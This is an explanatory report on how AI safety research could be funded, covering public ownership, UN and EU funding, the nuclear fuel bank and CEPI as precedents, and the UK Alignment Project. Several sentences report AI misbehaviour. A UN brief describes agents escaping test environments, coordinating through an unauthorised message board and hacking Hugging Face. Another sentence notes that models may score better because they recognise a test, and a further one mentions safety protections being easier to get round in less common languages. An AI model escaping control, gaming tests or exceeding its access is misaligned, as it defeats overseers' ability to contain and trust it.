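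The contributor also suggests that even a pause in AI development might not hurt the companies, because training ever larger models prevents them from making a profit. A pause could save them cash, but investors value these companies largely for what they expect future models to earn, and the fund's payout would depend on that valuation. A company could become more profitable during a pause while its share price and the public's payments fell sharply.

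Some people want public ownership because it would give the government more power over AI. Sanders says Americans must be able to slow the technology down. In *Lead, Own, Share*, Jacobine (2025) argues that public funds, with anything from minority stakes to majority control, would let democratic states influence how companies develop advanced AI. A company's directors can learn about a dangerous model before its release, sooner than a regulator, who may hear of it only after an accident.

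Sanders's bill would make a general slowdown difficult, though. It forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. The commission could ask one company to delay a model, but if it asked all of them, the companies could argue in court that it had broken this rule. A company that delayed alone might lose customers to the others, so the commission would still need Congress to pass a law that applied to all of them.

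It also matters who controls the votes. The discussion's contributor worries that a badly designed fund would concentrate power in the presidency. Under Sanders's bill, the president could choose commissioners only from lists supplied by Congress and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. Commissioners could not own AI shares, or work for an AI company for five years after leaving. The administration's current investments in private companies have no such commission. If the administration took 5% of OpenAI on the same terms, it could be deciding how strictly to test OpenAI's models while wanting the company's shares to rise.

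## The United Nations and the European Union

The United Nations (UN) and the European Union (EU) both spend money on behalf of many countries, but neither has so far spent much on AI safety research. Only the EU has a large research budget. Its members set that budget for seven years at a time, and it comes to more than €13 billion a year. The UN relies on contributions from its 193 members, which often arrive late, and it spends most of that money on things other than research.

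### Dues, gifts and the UN's shortage of cash

UN members must pay dues, called assessed contributions. According to a United Nations press release, the General Assembly first approves a budget, and officials then calculate how much each country owes. Each country's share depends mainly on the size of its economy. These dues fund the regular budget, which covers the UN's core staff and programmes, while peacekeeping has a separate budget (UN News, 2025).

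Voluntary contributions are money that governments, foundations or companies choose to give on top of the regular budget, usually for a purpose they name. The UN often keeps this money in a trust fund, a separate account with its own rules and its own committee to decide on spending. Any sizeable AI safety programme would need voluntary contributions, because the regular budget barely covers existing work.

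UN members owed $760 million to the regular budget at the end of 2024 and a record $1.57 billion a year later. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned all 193 ambassadors of "imminent financial collapse". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States alone owed nearly $2.2 billion, including its 2026 dues. Payments later recovered, and the UN's 2026 collections were the best in 20 years.

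A budget rule makes late payment more damaging. The UN must return the unspent part of its budget to its members, even when it underspent only because it didn't receive their dues. If it has a budget of $100 million but collects and spends only $90 million, it still owes its members a credit of $10 million, which comes out of the next year's cash. At the start of 2026 these credits came to $300 million.

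The United States has also sharply cut its voluntary funding for UN agencies, according to CTV News. A new trust fund for AI safety therefore could not count on money from the UN's largest contributor, which also has the most AI safety researchers.

### A panel that reviews research

The UN's main scientific body on AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, from more than 2,600 applicants. In March, the members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

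The panel reviews research but does not fund it. The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for an annual summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and for shorter briefs when the panel thinks they are needed. The reports must draw on existing research and leave out military uses. The resolution does not provide for grants or new experiments.

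It also gives the panel no budget. The Secretary-General has to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates", which in practice means borrowing staff from the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The panel's members are unpaid, but AEI, an American think tank, points out that producing reports still costs money and doubts that the UN can rely on its member states to provide it. Governments, companies and foundations may contribute, provided the gifts are public. A foundation could therefore pay for a better review of the evidence on deceptive models, but it could not use the panel to fund a laboratory that studies them.

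The rules that protect the panel's independence would suit a research fund. Members must disclose their financial and personal interests, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve. The United Nations says its officials do not review or approve the panel's findings.

Its briefs have already covered subjects that matter to safety researchers. One in September 2026 described how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises another, which found that users can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some less common languages. Findings like these may persuade a government to fund research, but it would still need its own way of choosing and paying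 researchers.

The panel's future is uncertain. The United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. An American delegate said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, Inquirer Plus reported. The General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel continues. A donor that attached a ten-year research programme to it would be taking a considerable risk.

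### The proposed Global Fund for AI

Guterres has also proposed a grant-making fund. The idea came from an expert advisory body, which recommended a global AI fund in September 2024. UN members then asked Guterres for ways to finance one voluntarily, and he responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

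Capacity-building here means helping countries use and develop AI for themselves. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend it over two to four years, mainly in countries with almost no computing power or trained staff. It would pay for skills, computing, data and AI models, and help governments write national AI strategies. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

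The proposal sets aside no money for AI safety research, although some of the spending could make AI safer. Officials who understand the technology can write better rules, and local experts can test models in languages that the developers neglected. But the fund is meant first for countries that lack reliable electricity for a data centre, and such countries are unlikely to have a group working on interpretability.

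Reserving a small share of the fund for safety research would make a difference, because existing funders give so little. One per cent of a $3 billion fund is $30 million, or $7.5 million to $15 million a year over the planned period, close to what Schmidt Sciences gave in 2025. Poorer countries could reasonably object if that money went to laboratories in California or London, so a share for testing models in neglected languages would be easier to defend than one for alignment theory.

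The fund's planned structure is fairly good. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries would sit on a steering committee, independent technical panels would assess projects, and the fund would publish its contributions and decisions. Guterres's report acknowledges that existing UN funds have little expertise in AI and do not always pay organisations outside the UN system. An independent laboratory could not apply until both problems were solved.

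### Where $3 billion might come from

Governments and foundations would supply most of the money. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion that way would require $30 trillion of those transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher.

The report cites as a precedent Unitaid, a global health organisation that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. At that pace, roughly $130 million a year, the AI fund would need about 23 years to reach $3 billion. Governments also made the airline charge compulsory, whereas technology companies would give to the AI fund voluntarily and could stop after one bad quarter.

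Even a compulsory levy can fail. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, was first funded by a 2% levy on projects in a carbon market. When that market collapsed, the fund had to turn to voluntary contributions from governments, according to UNU-CPR's *Workshop on Innovative Resource Mobilization Strategies for International Organizations* (2026). A levy on AI companies' revenue would similarly raise the least after a crash, when philanthropists whose wealth is in technology shares would also have less to give.

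Another option in the report is to issue bonds backed by governments' binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, as an international vaccine programme does. Investors buy the bonds, so the programme can spend the money at once. If the most dangerous years are close, this would suit AI safety better than a permanent endowment. However, a finance minister would have to commit several successors to funding a field that most voters have never heard of.

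### What has happened to the fund since 2025

The fund has a target but apparently no money. *Objective 5.9*, an entry in the United Nations' public progress tracker, marks a milestone as completed, but that milestone is only the submission of the report. In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that "Our target is $3 billion", which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (United Nations in India). In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). The fund was still only a proposal in late November, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the money.

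A cheaper part of the plan, a UN-backed network of AI training and research centres, has advanced further. Fudan University (2026) announced that the network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, with members from 19 countries and organisations. The centres plan to develop courses together and widen access to computing and data. They can contribute staff and equipment they already have, so the network did not have to wait for donors. AI safety institutes could share tests and computing in a similar way, but this would not fund salaries.

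### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks, develop it within a year and back it with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). allAfrica (2026) reported that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries also need common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

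He called for rules and oversight but offered no research money. If governments followed his call, they would need many more people who can evaluate advanced models and better methods for doing so, and someone would have to pay for both. A framework that required independent evaluation without financing it would probably leave AI companies to hire their own evaluators, which would make the evaluators less independent.

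The summit's closing document urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, which the proposed fund would also do. Participants suggested regional pools of AI chips, which safety researchers could also use if the pools' managers let them. They also called for support for an international initiative to keep advanced models under human control. This initiative is closer to safety research than the other proposals, but the summit did not specify how much funding it should receive.

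The UN moves slowly. The Global Fund for AI is still a proposal more than two years after the advisory body recommended it. Governments are paying more attention to AI. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But that month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A framework without the United States would leave out the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

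### The Venice proposal

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers. At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao called for a set of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. States, philanthropists and companies would contribute, and the funds would support research independent of the AI companies.

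Verification means checking whether a developer or a country is telling the truth about its AI systems. For example, a company might say that a model failed a test of whether it could help make a biological weapon. With a good verification method, a foreign government could confirm the result without getting the model or any dangerous details. Later methods might let countries check each other's compliance with a treaty. Rival governments could all gain from this work, so it is probably the easiest kind of safety research for them to finance together.

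The scientists wanted the funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. That would be far more than AI safety research gets now, since Anthropic's computing alone costs several times as much as all the grants in Manifund's table combined.

No such fund appears to have opened in the two years since. The UN's proposed fund is for access to AI, and the panel that Bengio now co-chairs makes no grants. The closest existing programme is the UK's alignment fund, which is much smaller and run by a national institute.

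The short Venice statement did not settle who would choose the grants, how much each country would pay, or whether Chinese and American laboratories could both receive money from the same fund. A smaller scheme could avoid most of these disputes. Two or three governments could each pay researchers in their own country to work on a shared verification problem and publish the results, so no money would have to cross a border.

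### Current AI

France and its partners launched Current AI, an international fund for AI, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It began with commitments of $400 million, and its founders hoped to reach $2.5 billion over five years. Its backers included about ten governments, foundations such as MacArthur and McGovern, and the companies Google and Salesforce.

Current AI supports what it calls public-interest AI. At its launch, it planned to open up high-quality data in fields such as health and education, pay for open-source tools, and make AI systems more accountable. The accountability work could overlap with safety evaluation. The rest is meant to let more people build and use AI, so it would clearly be wrong to count the whole $400 million as AI safety money.

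Current AI had funding commitments before it opened, while the UN spent more than a year discussing a fund that had none. Current AI did not need the agreement of 193 countries, and it offered governments something useful for joining, such as better data for their hospitals. An AI safety fund would have to offer its members a similar benefit, perhaps early access to new testing methods.

Google's contribution would deter groups that test Google's models, unless the fund kept each donor's money separate.

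### How the EU pays for research

Unlike the UN, the EU can fund research for several years at a time, because its treaties require it to have a multi-year research programme. The current one, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 and started with a budget of about €95 billion. Member states' payments to the EU are legal obligations, so a change of government in one country does not stop the grants.

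Most of Horizon Europe's joint projects begin with a call for proposals. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a work programme that lists topics and the money available for each. Researchers apply by a deadline, and independent experts give each proposal up to five points each for scientific quality, likely impact and plan of work. The Commission then funds the highest-scoring proposals until the money for that topic runs out. For a research project, it normally pays all direct costs plus 25% for overheads.

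The European Research Council (ERC) has about €16 billion of the Horizon Europe budget and sets no topics. Individual researchers propose their own projects, and panels of scientists judge them on quality alone. A Starting Grant, for early-career researchers, is normally worth up to €1.5 million over five years, and an Advanced Grant, for established researchers, up to €2.5 million.

An alignment researcher with a strong academic record can apply for a European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grant without waiting for the Commission to take an interest in alignment. If ten of them won Starting Grants in one year, they would receive up to €15 million between them. But in 2025 the ERC funded only 478 of 3,928 Starting Grant applications, or about 12%. Its panels, made up mostly of academics, may also undervalue researchers whose best work appeared in blog posts or company reports.

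The third route is a contract with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. The AI Office specifies the service it is buying, such as a set of tests, whereas a grant supports a project that the researchers designed.

### Money for the safety of general-purpose models

The clearest example of EU spending on the risks of advanced AI is one of these contracts. In July 2025 the AI Office invited bids worth up to €9.08 million for technical help with AI safety. It divided the work into six parts:

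- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over AI systems
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society
- software for testing AI agents

This list is much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than most government programmes are. An official regulator was paying for work on loss of control, which philanthropists close to effective altruism had funded almost alone for years.

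The safety contract is small, however, averaging about €1.5 million for each part, roughly the size of one Starting Grant. In October 2025 the Commission said it aimed to raise Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion, and the whole contract equals about 0.3% of that amount.

Horizon Europe also invited proposals in 2025 for methods of assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Other topics covered "trustworthy" or "robust" AI, often for use in factories or hospitals. Those terms can cover projects on robots that work in bad lighting as well as projects on deceptive models, so the titles of calls are a poor guide to how much the EU spends on AI safety.

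Researchers with a grant usually own their results and must make their publications freely available. Under a contract, the Commission normally owns what it has paid for and can decide what to publish. An evaluator who wants to build a public reputation or warn people about a model would therefore be better off with a grant, though some secrecy is sensible for tests involving biological weapons.

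The European Commission is not a shareholder in OpenAI or Anthropic, so a group that tests their models could take its money without the conflict of interest that rules out the OpenAI Foundation or MGX. Few of the other new sources have this advantage. However, the Commission wants Europe's own AI industry to succeed, and in early 2025 the EU launched an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. A group whose tests embarrassed a leading European company might therefore worry about its next grant application, although outside experts score the proposals.

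### Slow calls and large partnerships

Applicants for a Horizon Europe grant can expect to wait about eight months between the deadline and the signed agreement. The Commission takes up to five months to judge the proposals and another three to complete the paperwork. Before applications open, officials have to draft the topic and consult member states. The 2025 work programme appeared in May of that year, so many of its projects could not begin until 2026, even though officials had written their topics before May 2025.

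This delay matters more in AI than in most sciences. A team that proposed in 2025 to study the best available models would find them out of date before its first experiment. Long projects on lasting problems, such as how to prove that a system has a certain property, suit the EU's timetable better than tests of the latest release.

Joint projects normally need at least three organisations from three different countries, including at least one in an EU member state. Many projects have far more partners. If eight partners share €6 million equally over four years, each receives €187,500 a year, of which €37,500 covers overheads. The rest might employ one or two researchers. The partners also have to hold meetings and write reports together, which is a heavy burden for a non-profit with ten staff. Larger partnerships can help a young field by bringing in university departments that have never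 worked on AI safety.

Eligibility depends on where an organisation is based. Countries outside the EU can become associated with Horizon Europe, usually by paying into it, and their researchers can then receive grants. Norway and the UK are both associated, the UK having rejoined in 2024. An American laboratory such as Redwood Research can take part in many projects but normally cannot receive funding. It would have to set up a European branch or let a European partner do the funded work. Researchers of any nationality can receive an ERC grant if a host institution in the EU or an associated country employs them.

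These rules make EU money a poor substitute for an emergency grant. If Coefficient stopped funding a European laboratory, the laboratory might close before it could complete an application. The EU is much better at supporting a university group for four or five years, which could free philanthropists to fund urgent work and the organisations that EU rules exclude.

### The budget from 2028

In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next Horizon Europe programme, which would run from 2028 to 2034. That is almost twice the current programme's original budget, before adjusting for inflation. National governments must agree unanimously on the EU's overall budget, and the European Parliament must consent to it, so the final figure could be much lower.

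The Commission also wants to link the research programme closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund, which is meant to strengthen European industry. This could draw money towards AI products and away from research into their dangers. Safety researchers can argue that hospitals and banks are more likely to buy well-tested AI systems. This argument is stronger for reliability testing than for research on systems more capable than any now in use.

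If the EU reserved 0.1 per cent of the proposed budget for AI safety, it would provide €175 million over seven years, or €25 million a year. That is a small fraction of what Coefficient commits in a year. The EU could do this without creating a new institution or changing the treaties, but the Commission would have to write the topics, and the national officials who help to shape each work programme would have to support them.

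## The nuclear fuel bank and CEPI as precedents

Governments have at least twice joined philanthropists in paying to reduce a global risk. The nuclear fuel bank began with an American investor's offer of $50 million, and Norway, Kuwait and the UAE also contributed. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics, began with $460 million from three governments and two foundations.

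### Buffett's offer

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. A country can buy it abroad or make its own, but the enrichment plants that make it can also make material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, could discourage countries from building these plants by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium for any member whose supplier cut it off. Diplomats had discussed such a reserve for decades without funding it.

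Sam Nunn, a former US senator, ran the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity that works to prevent the use of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He took the idea for the fuel bank to one of NTI's advisers, the investor Warren Buffett. NTI's history of the project, *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), puts the estimated cost at $150 million. Nunn suggested that governments match Buffett's money one for one, but Buffett wanted them to give two dollars for each of his, so that they would have to do more than express support.

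NTI announced the offer in September 2006. The IAEA reported at the time that NTI would give the $50 million only if, within two years, member states contributed a further $100 million, in cash or uranium, and the IAEA approved the reserve. NTI left every other decision, including where to put the uranium and who could have it, to the agency and its members.

The pledges arrived over 15 months:

| Government | Date | Pledge | Running total |
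|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 2007 | about $50m | $50m |
| Norway | February 2008 | $5m | $55m |
| UAE | August 2008 | $10m | $65m |
| European Union | December 2008 | up to €24.4m | about $97m |
| Kuwait | March 2009 | $10m | about $107m |

The last two totals follow from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI/IAEA Fuel Bank Hits $100 Million Milestone*, which gives total commitments after Kuwait joined as about $157 million, including Buffett's.

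Buffett's match was all or nothing. When governments had pledged $97 million, NTI still owed the IAEA nothing. Kuwait's $10 million then met the financial condition for the whole $50 million. Earlier donors had less certain leverage. If Norway's $5 million raised the chance of reaching the target by ten percentage points, it brought in $5 million of Buffett's money on average. Some AI safety laboratories instead limit Coefficient's share of their budgets, so each outside dollar lets them accept a little more from Coefficient.

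The original deadline passed in September 2008 with only about $65 million pledged. NucNet, a nuclear industry news service, had reported that August that the deadline was now September 2009, and Buffett eventually granted three one-year extensions. Repeated extensions make later deadlines less believable, but Buffett agreed to them only when NTI's staff could show progress. The staff thought that governments would have felt no pressure to act without a deadline. Having one also ensured that early donors' money could not sit idle forever.

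### Why governments paid

Governments had their own reasons to contribute, as they were worried about Iran's enrichment programme and about other countries that might start one. Norway's representative at the IAEA, Kåre Aas, called the contribution "not a difficult decision", because the bank would discourage new enrichment while helping countries that wanted nuclear power. Norway had also worked with NTI on replacing highly enriched uranium in civilian uses.

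The UAE was planning nuclear power stations and had already decided to buy their fuel abroad. Its ambassador, Hamad Alkaabi, said some countries suspected that the bank was part of a plan to take away their right to enrich uranium. The UAE hoped that its support, as a Middle Eastern country with a nuclear programme, would ease that suspicion.

Each contributor also got a share in a much larger project. Norway paid about 3% of the fuel bank's funding and got the same protection from the spread of enrichment plants as any other country. Shared benefits like this usually encourage free riding, but Buffett's condition made free riding riskier because his $50 million could be lost if too many governments held back.

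It is hard to know how much of the government money came because of Buffett's offer. After decades of failing to finance a reserve, governments funded one within three years of the offer, which suggests that it mattered a good deal. But concern about Iran was rising over the same years and might have led them to give some of the money anyway.

The Norwegian and Gulf contributions to the fuel bank came from governments, not from their sovereign wealth funds. The UAE's envoy for nuclear cooperation delivered the country's pledge to the head of the IAEA, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) named the governments of Norway and Kuwait as donors in its announcements. NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors* lists no wealth fund. The bank is a precedent for approaching a foreign ministry about AI safety, but it provides little evidence about researchers' chances of getting funding from NBIM or Mubadala.

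Donors paid nearly all the money they had pledged. Norway, Kuwait and the UAE paid in full. The United States paid $49.54 million, the EU paid €22.8 million of a possible €24.4 million, and Kazakhstan added $400,000. The IAEA now puts the total at $150 million rather than $157 million, probably because the euro had lost value against the dollar.

### Why it took thirteen years

Raising the money took two and a half years, less than a fifth of the time between Buffett's offer and the last delivery of uranium. The IAEA's board then took another 21 months to approve the bank. Some members feared for their right to enrich uranium, and the agency had to assure them in writing that countries could use the bank without giving up that right. Others may have resented a private charity making proposals to governments. NTI's staff had passes for the boardroom but chose to stay out during the vote. The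 board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and one member absent.

Finding a site for the uranium took longest. Kazakhstan, the only country to volunteer, formally offered to host it in 2011 but did not sign an agreement with the IAEA until August 2015. They first had to agree on how much uranium the site would hold and which safety and security standards would apply. In 2014 Nunn publicly urged them to finish. Kazakhstan agreed to pay for the building and the storage, and the IAEA pays it one euro a year.

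The IAEA then needed transit agreements with Russia and China, a new building and 90 tonnes of uranium. The uranium was its largest single purchase ever, according to the European External Action Service's *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational* (2019). The IAEA signed contracts with the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom in November 2018. It received 32 cylinders in October 2019 and the other 28 in December (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019)).

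About two thirds of the thirteen years came after the board's vote, and most of that time was spent on problems specific to storing uranium, such as negotiating a transit agreement with China. A fund for AI safety research would avoid these problems. But raising the money and getting the board's vote alone took more than four years, which may be too slow for AI safety.

### A reserve that nobody has used

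As of the storage plant's latest report on the matter, in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, no country had asked for any of the uranium. The bank can succeed without such requests, because a country that trusts the reserve may decide against building an enrichment plant and buy fuel commercially without ever needing the reserve.

It is hard to tell whether any country has done this. The UAE had ruled out enrichment for its own reasons. Iran kept enriching, and in May 2026 it still held uranium close to weapons grade, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). The donors know that they bought 90 tonnes of uranium, but they can't be sure that this made nuclear war less likely. Governments were still willing to pay because the purchase itself was definite.

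### How CEPI pools its money

CEPI grew out of the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014. Four independent reviews of that epidemic called for a better way to develop vaccines before an outbreak. The governments of Norway and India founded CEPI with the Gates Foundation, the British health foundation Wellcome and the World Economic Forum.

CEPI launched on 18 January 2017 with $460 million, almost half of the $1 billion it wanted for its first five years (CEPI, 2017). Japan promised $125 million over that period, Norway promised about $120 million, and Germany began with €10 million for one year. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome promised $100 million each, together about 43% of the money. CEPI's announcement attached no matching condition to their gifts, so the fund had that $200 million whether or not governments contributed.

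Much of this goes into a shared fund, which CEPI's staff can spend on whichever vaccines look most promising. Some donors instead earmark their money for a particular purpose. In 2026 the European Commission, the US State Department, South Korea and Italy gave money for vaccines against one type of Ebola, and CEPI added some of its general funds. A donor that needs to show voters a specific result can therefore take part without controlling the rest of the budget.

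### Choosing vaccines and setting terms

CEPI begins by choosing diseases. Its first three targets were MERS, Lassa and Nipah, viruses that had caused outbreaks and could cause much larger ones. It then invited researchers and companies anywhere in the world to propose vaccines, aiming to develop two good candidates for each disease.

Backing several candidates protects CEPI against the failure of any one of them. By August 2026 it was supporting five vaccines, based on different technologies, against the Bundibugyo type of Ebola. The fifth came from the Egyptian company Minapharm, which will receive up to $16.5 million, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). That award covers laboratory work and a first small trial in people, so CEPI can see the results before it pays for a larger trial.

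CEPI does not decide by itself which vaccines reach that stage. An independent group at the World Health Organization recommended two Bundibugyo vaccines for a large trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the country's medicines regulator approved the first of them. A Congolese research institute and the University of Antwerp run the trial. Dividing these roles makes it harder for a funder to favour a project it has already spent heavily on.

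CEPI also negotiates over who will get a successful vaccine. For the first Bundibugyo vaccine in the trial, the University of Oxford and the vaccine's manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, have committed with CEPI to supply affected countries quickly and affordably. The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses, some of them for wider use if the vaccine works. CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) argues that access has to be planned during the research, and lists legal liability among the obstacles to resolve early.

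An AI safety fund could set similar terms, such as requiring a laboratory to publish its methods or to let every developer use a new safety test for free. These terms would change little for most laboratories, which publish their work anyway. They would matter more if the fund paid companies, which might prefer to keep a useful technique from their rivals.

### Results in an epidemic

The Bundibugyo outbreak is a severe test of CEPI. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by 30 November 2026. There was no approved vaccine against Bundibugyo. Oxford's vaccine entered a large trial that day, alongside an existing vaccine for a related virus, which researchers had been testing against Bundibugyo since October.

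Even a fund created for epidemics can prepare for the wrong virus. In 2017 CEPI prioritised vaccines against MERS, Lassa and Nipah, and planned only to explore supporting vaccines against several types of Ebola. Nearly ten years later, the people most at risk from Bundibugyo, a type of Ebola, had no proven protection against it.

CEPI's earlier work did help researchers respond quickly. The Oxford vaccine uses the same technology as the university's COVID-19 vaccine, so its developers did not have to start from nothing. CEPI credits its earlier spending on adaptable technologies and research networks for the speed of the response. It made this claim while asking for more money, but having five candidates within months of an outbreak is strong evidence for it.

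### Keeping governments interested

CEPI has to raise money again every five years, and this has not become easier. In 2022 the Gates Foundation and Wellcome pledged first, with $300 million between them, followed by the UK with £160 million and Japan with $300 million. Devex, an international development news service, nevertheless called the fundraising round underwhelming, and some governments pledged for less than the full five years.

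CEPI wants another $2.5 billion for 2027 to 2031. In September 2026 Norway pledged NOK 1 billion ($106 million) and the UK up to £100 million ($134 million) (CEPI (2026)). Together these pledges would cover just under a tenth of the target. Norway pledged the same amount in kroner in 2017, when the krone was worth more, and the UK pledged considerably more in 2022. Norway's minister of international development announced its pledge, so this money too came from the government rather than the oil fund. Norway's pledge would pay for five AI safety centres at the top of the Research Council's range.

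Pandemic preparedness has lost political support only a few years after COVID-19. In the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, Shingai Machingaidze of CEPI blames political instability and weak economies for falling investment. In 2025, the United States dissolved USAID, the development agency that had managed its relations with CEPI and held the American seat on CEPI's council of investors.

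However, the United States supplies only about 6% of the total, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*. The United States also later pledged $50 million for work on Ebola. CEPI could probably survive losing any one government's funding.

### The Pandemic Fund

The World Bank's Pandemic Fund also pools money for preparedness, but it helps countries strengthen their own defences instead of paying companies to develop vaccines. Ghana, for example, is using it to prepare for public health emergencies (Pkhakadze, 2026, *The Pandemic Fund 2026 2nd Quarter Newsletter*).

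A similar fund for AI could help governments hire and train people to test advanced models. It would suit countries that want an AI safety institute but have few specialists, and each government could show a domestic benefit. It would be less useful for difficult research problems, because dividing the money among many countries would leave little for any one team.

### What an AI safety fund would buy

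Buffett could make his offer in one sentence because the money had a clear purpose. The IAEA could describe the uranium in a contract, compare suppliers' prices and inspect the cylinders when they arrived. Nobody can write a similar contract for a solution to deceptive AI, but some things that safety researchers need are easier to specify, such as computing power reserved for independent researchers, or a secure building where outside evaluators can examine unreleased models. A philanthropist who wanted to repeat Buffett's offer would do better to start with one of these than with alignment as a whole.

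The offer would also need to define new money, since otherwise a government could relabel part of its existing AI budget and claim the match without paying for anything extra. The fuel bank avoided most of this problem because governments paid into a new project at the IAEA.

Vaccines are harder to specify in advance than uranium, but researchers agree on how to test them. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 vaccinated people fall ill, compared with 50 out of 1,000 similar unvaccinated people. The vaccine has prevented 40 of the 50 expected cases, so it is 80% effective. A regulator can then weigh that benefit against any side effects.

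AI researchers can produce similar-looking figures. A new training method might reduce deceptive answers in a test from 50 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000. But the model may have behaved better because it recognised the test, whereas a virus cannot recognise a trial. A method that works on today's models may also fail on more capable ones, which worry safety researchers most. A fund that paid only for improved scores could fund methods that improve test results without making models safer.

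This objection is weaker for some kinds of safety research. Testers can measure how often users get round a model's protections, and can repeat the test when a new model appears. Interpretability and alignment theory are closer to basic science, which governments already fund without knowing what it will produce, as the EU does through the European Research Council. CEPI itself funds technologies for viruses that nobody has identified yet, so its donors accept some uncertainty about results.

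The two fields also differ in what companies need. Vaccine developers need CEPI's money because outbreak vaccines may never have enough paying customers. The leading AI companies already spend billions of dollars on computing, so a public grant would hardly change their plans. Researchers need access to these companies' models more than the companies need research funding. A government could offer to pay for the research on condition that the companies provide access, or it could require access by law.

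Motivating funders may be the greatest obstacle. CEPI's founders acted after an epidemic had killed thousands of people and four reviews had set out what to do. AI has caused no comparable disaster. Waiting for one would be a bad plan, since the worst AI accidents might leave little chance to prepare for the next. The fuel bank is a more encouraging precedent because governments paid for it before anything had gone wrong, though they were already worried about Iran.

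The bank also shows that rivals can work together on a narrow project. An American charity proposed it, Russia enriched some of the uranium, and Russia and China agreed to let the fuel cross their territory. None of them gained a military advantage from it. The verification research in the Venice proposal might attract similar support. NTI's decision to let the IAEA and its members set the rules may also be worth copying. Governments that suspect AI safety is an excuse to hold them back would have less reason to object if they had helped write the conditions.

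A fund as large as CEPI would change the field considerably. CEPI's target of $2.5 billion over five years comes to $500 million a year, twice what Manifund's compiler expects from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. But CEPI started with less than $100 million a year, and two foundations were willing to supply nearly half of that.

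## The UK's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund much smaller than CEPI, already pools money from governments, companies and charities for alignment research. It is run by the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks for the British government. The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million, according to the UK Government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 it had over £27 million, or about $36 million.

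That is less than 4% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, but almost twice what Manifund's compiler expects from Schmidt Sciences. The fund is larger relative to spending on alignment alone. An analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million.

### Sixteen backers and three published sums

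The UK AI Security Institute lists sixteen backers of the Alignment Project, including itself. The other public bodies are two British research funders, two Canadian organisations and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Four are companies, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The rest are philanthropic funders and investment firms, including Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations in AI safety and biosecurity.

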